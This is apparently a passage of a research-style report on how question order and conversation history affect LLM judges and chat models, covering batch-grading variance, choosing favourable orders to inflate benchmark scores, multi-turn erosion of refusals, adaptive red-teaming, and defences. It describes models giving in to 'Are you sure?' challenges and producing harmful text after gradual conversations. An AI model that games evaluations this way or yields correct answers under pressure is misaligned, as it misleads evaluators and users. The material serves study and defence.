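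No published experiment seems to have tested whether someone can exploit question order on purpose, but Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how much a model's verdict on one item depends on the other items in its batch. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether 2,000 social media comments were harmful and whether 2,000 short science answers were correct, in batches of 25. Randomly regrouping the same items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, while trivial edits, such as rewording the instructions, changed at most 8%. Four larger models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions in new batches. On star ratings of reviews, an easier task, the five smaller models changed only 3% to 4%.

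An accuracy check would miss most of this, because the models' rankings of the items matched human labels almost as well in batches as one at a time. The models' confidence was also little help in detecting it. Qwen3 4B marked one science answer correct on its own but only partly correct in two of three random batches, with at least 85% confidence every time.

Most of the variation came from an item's own position and the order of the other items. Which items shared the batch accounted for only 11% to 22%. Someone who can add submissions but can't arrange them would therefore have limited influence, unless unusually good or bad submissions have a larger effect than the random ones in this experiment. It is also hard to predict whether added submissions would raise or lower another submission's mark. Weak neighbours might make it look better by contrast, but their low marks might pull its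 mark down.

It would be much easier to try several arrangements and keep the best. Suppose a borderline answer passes in 30% of random batches. Someone who can run five independent batches and choose among the results has a chance of

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

of getting a pass. Access to repeated runs is therefore worth more than any theory about which order helps.

### Choosing an order for a published score

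The same trick would work on a published evaluation if the person controls the test or decides which results to report. A benchmark that asks each question in a new session has no order to exploit. If questions share a session and a model's score has a standard deviation of one point across random orders, the best of ten orders will score about 1.5 points above the average, which could decide the ranking of two close models.

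Larger gains are possible in some tests, as the reordered examples for GPT-3 and the omitted PISA booklets in Germany showed. A dishonest evaluator could exploit this, but there seems to be no documented case.

Honest choices can also change a score. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passed some requests to a weaker model for safety reasons. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, one evaluator included the weaker model's answers in Fable's score. Another, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. An evaluator who suspects order matters can publish results for several question orders to show readers the range.

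### Leading a chat model towards an answer it would refuse

Published work has found that conversations that are long or build gradually can weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. For example, the model might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

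Developers now test conversations as well as single requests, and the results can differ. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns. The same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request.

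A model may fail in a long conversation because the user argued, invented a reason for the request or kept asking, rather than because of the order of the questions. The direction of an order effect is also uncertain. In Jordan's experiment, an earlier refusal made some models more willing to answer and others less willing.

### Why fixed test conversations go out of date

Developers have to keep changing these tests. Anthropic updated part of its multi-turn testing for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new adversarial behaviour. OpenAI said in August 2026 that models were scoring close to the maximum on its older safety tests, so it had built harder ones from cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model can look better on these harder tests partly because some of the old models' failures happened by chance and wouldn't recur if those models were tested again.

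*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed conversations with adaptive testing. In the adaptive method, a small language model wrote the user's messages and was rewarded during training whenever the model under test failed. After a few thousand queries, nearly half of its attempts to make the tested model abandon a correct answer succeeded, as did about a fifth of its attempts to make it ignore a preference the user had mentioned earlier and about three-quarters of its attempts to make it produce harmful text.

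Fixed conversations published in early 2024 almost never led four of the five models to abandon correct answers. The small model also rarely succeeded without training, so its success came from learning from the other model's replies. A fixed conversation can't adapt to a new model's replies because its messages were written before that model existed. The new model may handle those messages well and still fail on slightly different ones.

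On remembering preferences, however, fixed tests found more failures than the adaptive method in three of the five models and fewer in the two largest. Adaptive testing also tends to settle on one tactic that works, so a high success rate doesn't mean the model has many different weaknesses. It also doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

The study is also weak evidence about question order. The tester did not reliably succeed more often with two messages than with one, and it made models abandon correct answers mainly by telling them they were wrong.

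### "Are you sure?" is a different effect

A user's challenge is about the answer the model just gave, whereas the ten spelling questions before *seperate* have no bearing on whether *seperate* is correct. Both can change what a model says, but a model unaffected by earlier questions may still give in when a user doubts its answer.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, repeated one short challenge nine times after a maths question. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 41% to a low of 36% when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and to 29% when it was "You are wrong". When the researchers repeated 500 of the questions nine times with no challenge, its accuracy varied by less than three percentage points, so repetition alone explains little of the loss.

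On a much harder exam, where GPT-4.1 Nano began at about 10%, the same challenges raised accuracy by about two points. Random switching could explain both results. Let *w* be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and *r* the chance that a wrong one becomes right. If these chances stay the same, accuracy moves towards

*r* ÷ (*r* + *w*)

If *r* is 5% and *w* is 10%, that level is 33%. A model that starts at 41% will lose accuracy, and one that starts at 10% will gain it.

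More accurate models aren't necessarily better at keeping their correct answers when challenged. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) used eight kinds of challenge, including insults and claims of expertise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 85% of the time at first but averaged 63% over the later rounds, while GPT-4o went from 78% to 71%. In one experiment, each conversation contained all eight challenges in a random order. This kept any one sequence from determining the result, but an average over random orders can't show whether some sequences cause more errors than others.

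### Separate sessions and random order

Grading each submission in a new session removes the influence of its neighbours completely. It need not cost much more than batching, because services charge less to reread instructions they have stored. Temkit warns that new sessions give up this saving, but they lose it only on the history, not on instructions that every session shares. Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per item as

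separate sessions with stored instructions: *c* × *S* + *L*

batches of *k* items: *S* ÷ *k* + *L*

where *S* is the length of the instructions, *L* the length of an item, and *c* the price of stored text as a share of the normal price. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, 100 tokens per item and a *c* of 0.1, a separate session costs as much as 200 ordinary tokens, compared with 140 in a batch of 25. Without stored instructions it would cost 1,100. Anthropic and OpenAI only store text above a minimum length, so short instructions may not qualify.

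Marking each submission in a separate session doesn't protect against instructions hidden in the submission. It also doesn't prevent carryover between criteria if the model marks several in one reply. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), marking criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of two models more lenient. The separate verdict isn't always better, either. In four of Xie and Alanwar's ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict from 15 random batches agreed with the human label more often than the separate verdict did when the two differed.

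If submissions must share a session, a random order drawn after the deadline stops anyone from planning their position. This takes almost no effort, but a submission's mark still depends partly on luck. The organiser should draw the order once and record it before grading, since anyone who can redraw it can keep going until they get an order they like. Temkit also suggests watching the share of submissions accepted so far, which works best with a random order.

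Grading a batch in several random orders and taking the majority verdict helps less than one might expect. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, nine orders cost nine times as much and left more than half of the disagreement between batches. If half of all items pass, and the batch contributes a small share *D* of the variation in scores, the share of decisions that differ between two batches is about

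√(2*D*) ÷ π

A *D* of 1% therefore changes about 4.5% of decisions. Even if averaging cut *D* to a ninth, it would cut the number of changed decisions only to a third. Voting reduces that number by less, because it discards how close each score was to the pass mark and because every order contains the same neighbours.

### Checking the whole conversation

A chat service can't shuffle a user's messages or answer each one in isolation without ruining the conversation. But it can check the whole conversation, so that splitting a request over many messages no longer hides its purpose. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test with images, models often answered harmless early questions well but failed to become more careful when the conversation turned dangerous.

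In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI described training ChatGPT to use such context and introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. In long conversations designed to be difficult, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. The work covers only self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may later extend the methods to areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

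This defence deliberately creates carryover by letting earlier messages change the reply to a request that looks harmless on its own. It can therefore treat an innocent user unfairly. OpenAI's summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors that could affect a later conversation. False alarms are also hard to avoid when danger is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a check catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 100 harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

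Checking the whole transcript also takes more computing than checking single messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes three detectors that have to read the full transcript. They were almost perfect on artificial conversations like those used to develop them, but that doesn't guarantee they would work on real ones. The paper does not use another set of conversations as its main comparison because the dangerous and safe conversations in it differed in length, so a detector could have picked up on length instead of danger.

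### Asking again in a new session

Where only a few verdicts have serious consequences, an easier precaution is to batch everything and then repeat those few in new sessions that leave out the old marks. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that earlier scores compromise the independence of later ones. Its experiment compared an answer presented alone, as a revision, and as a revision with a random failing score attached. The revision without a score separates the effect of the number from the effect of knowing that someone has already assessed the work.

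The organiser should also choose which items to repeat by a rule set in advance, such as every mark within a certain distance of the pass mark, on either side. Repeating only the items on which the model seems unsure would miss some unstable decisions, because 6% to 21% of the decisions that Xie and Alanwar's models were sure of in isolation still changed between batches. Repeating only the failures would give weak submissions a second chance and leave lucky passes unchecked. If every failure led to one independent retry, a borderline answer with a 30% chance of passing would pass 51% of the time.

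Asking again in a new session is less useful for requests that a chat model should refuse, because the danger may be clear only from earlier messages, which the new session doesn't include.
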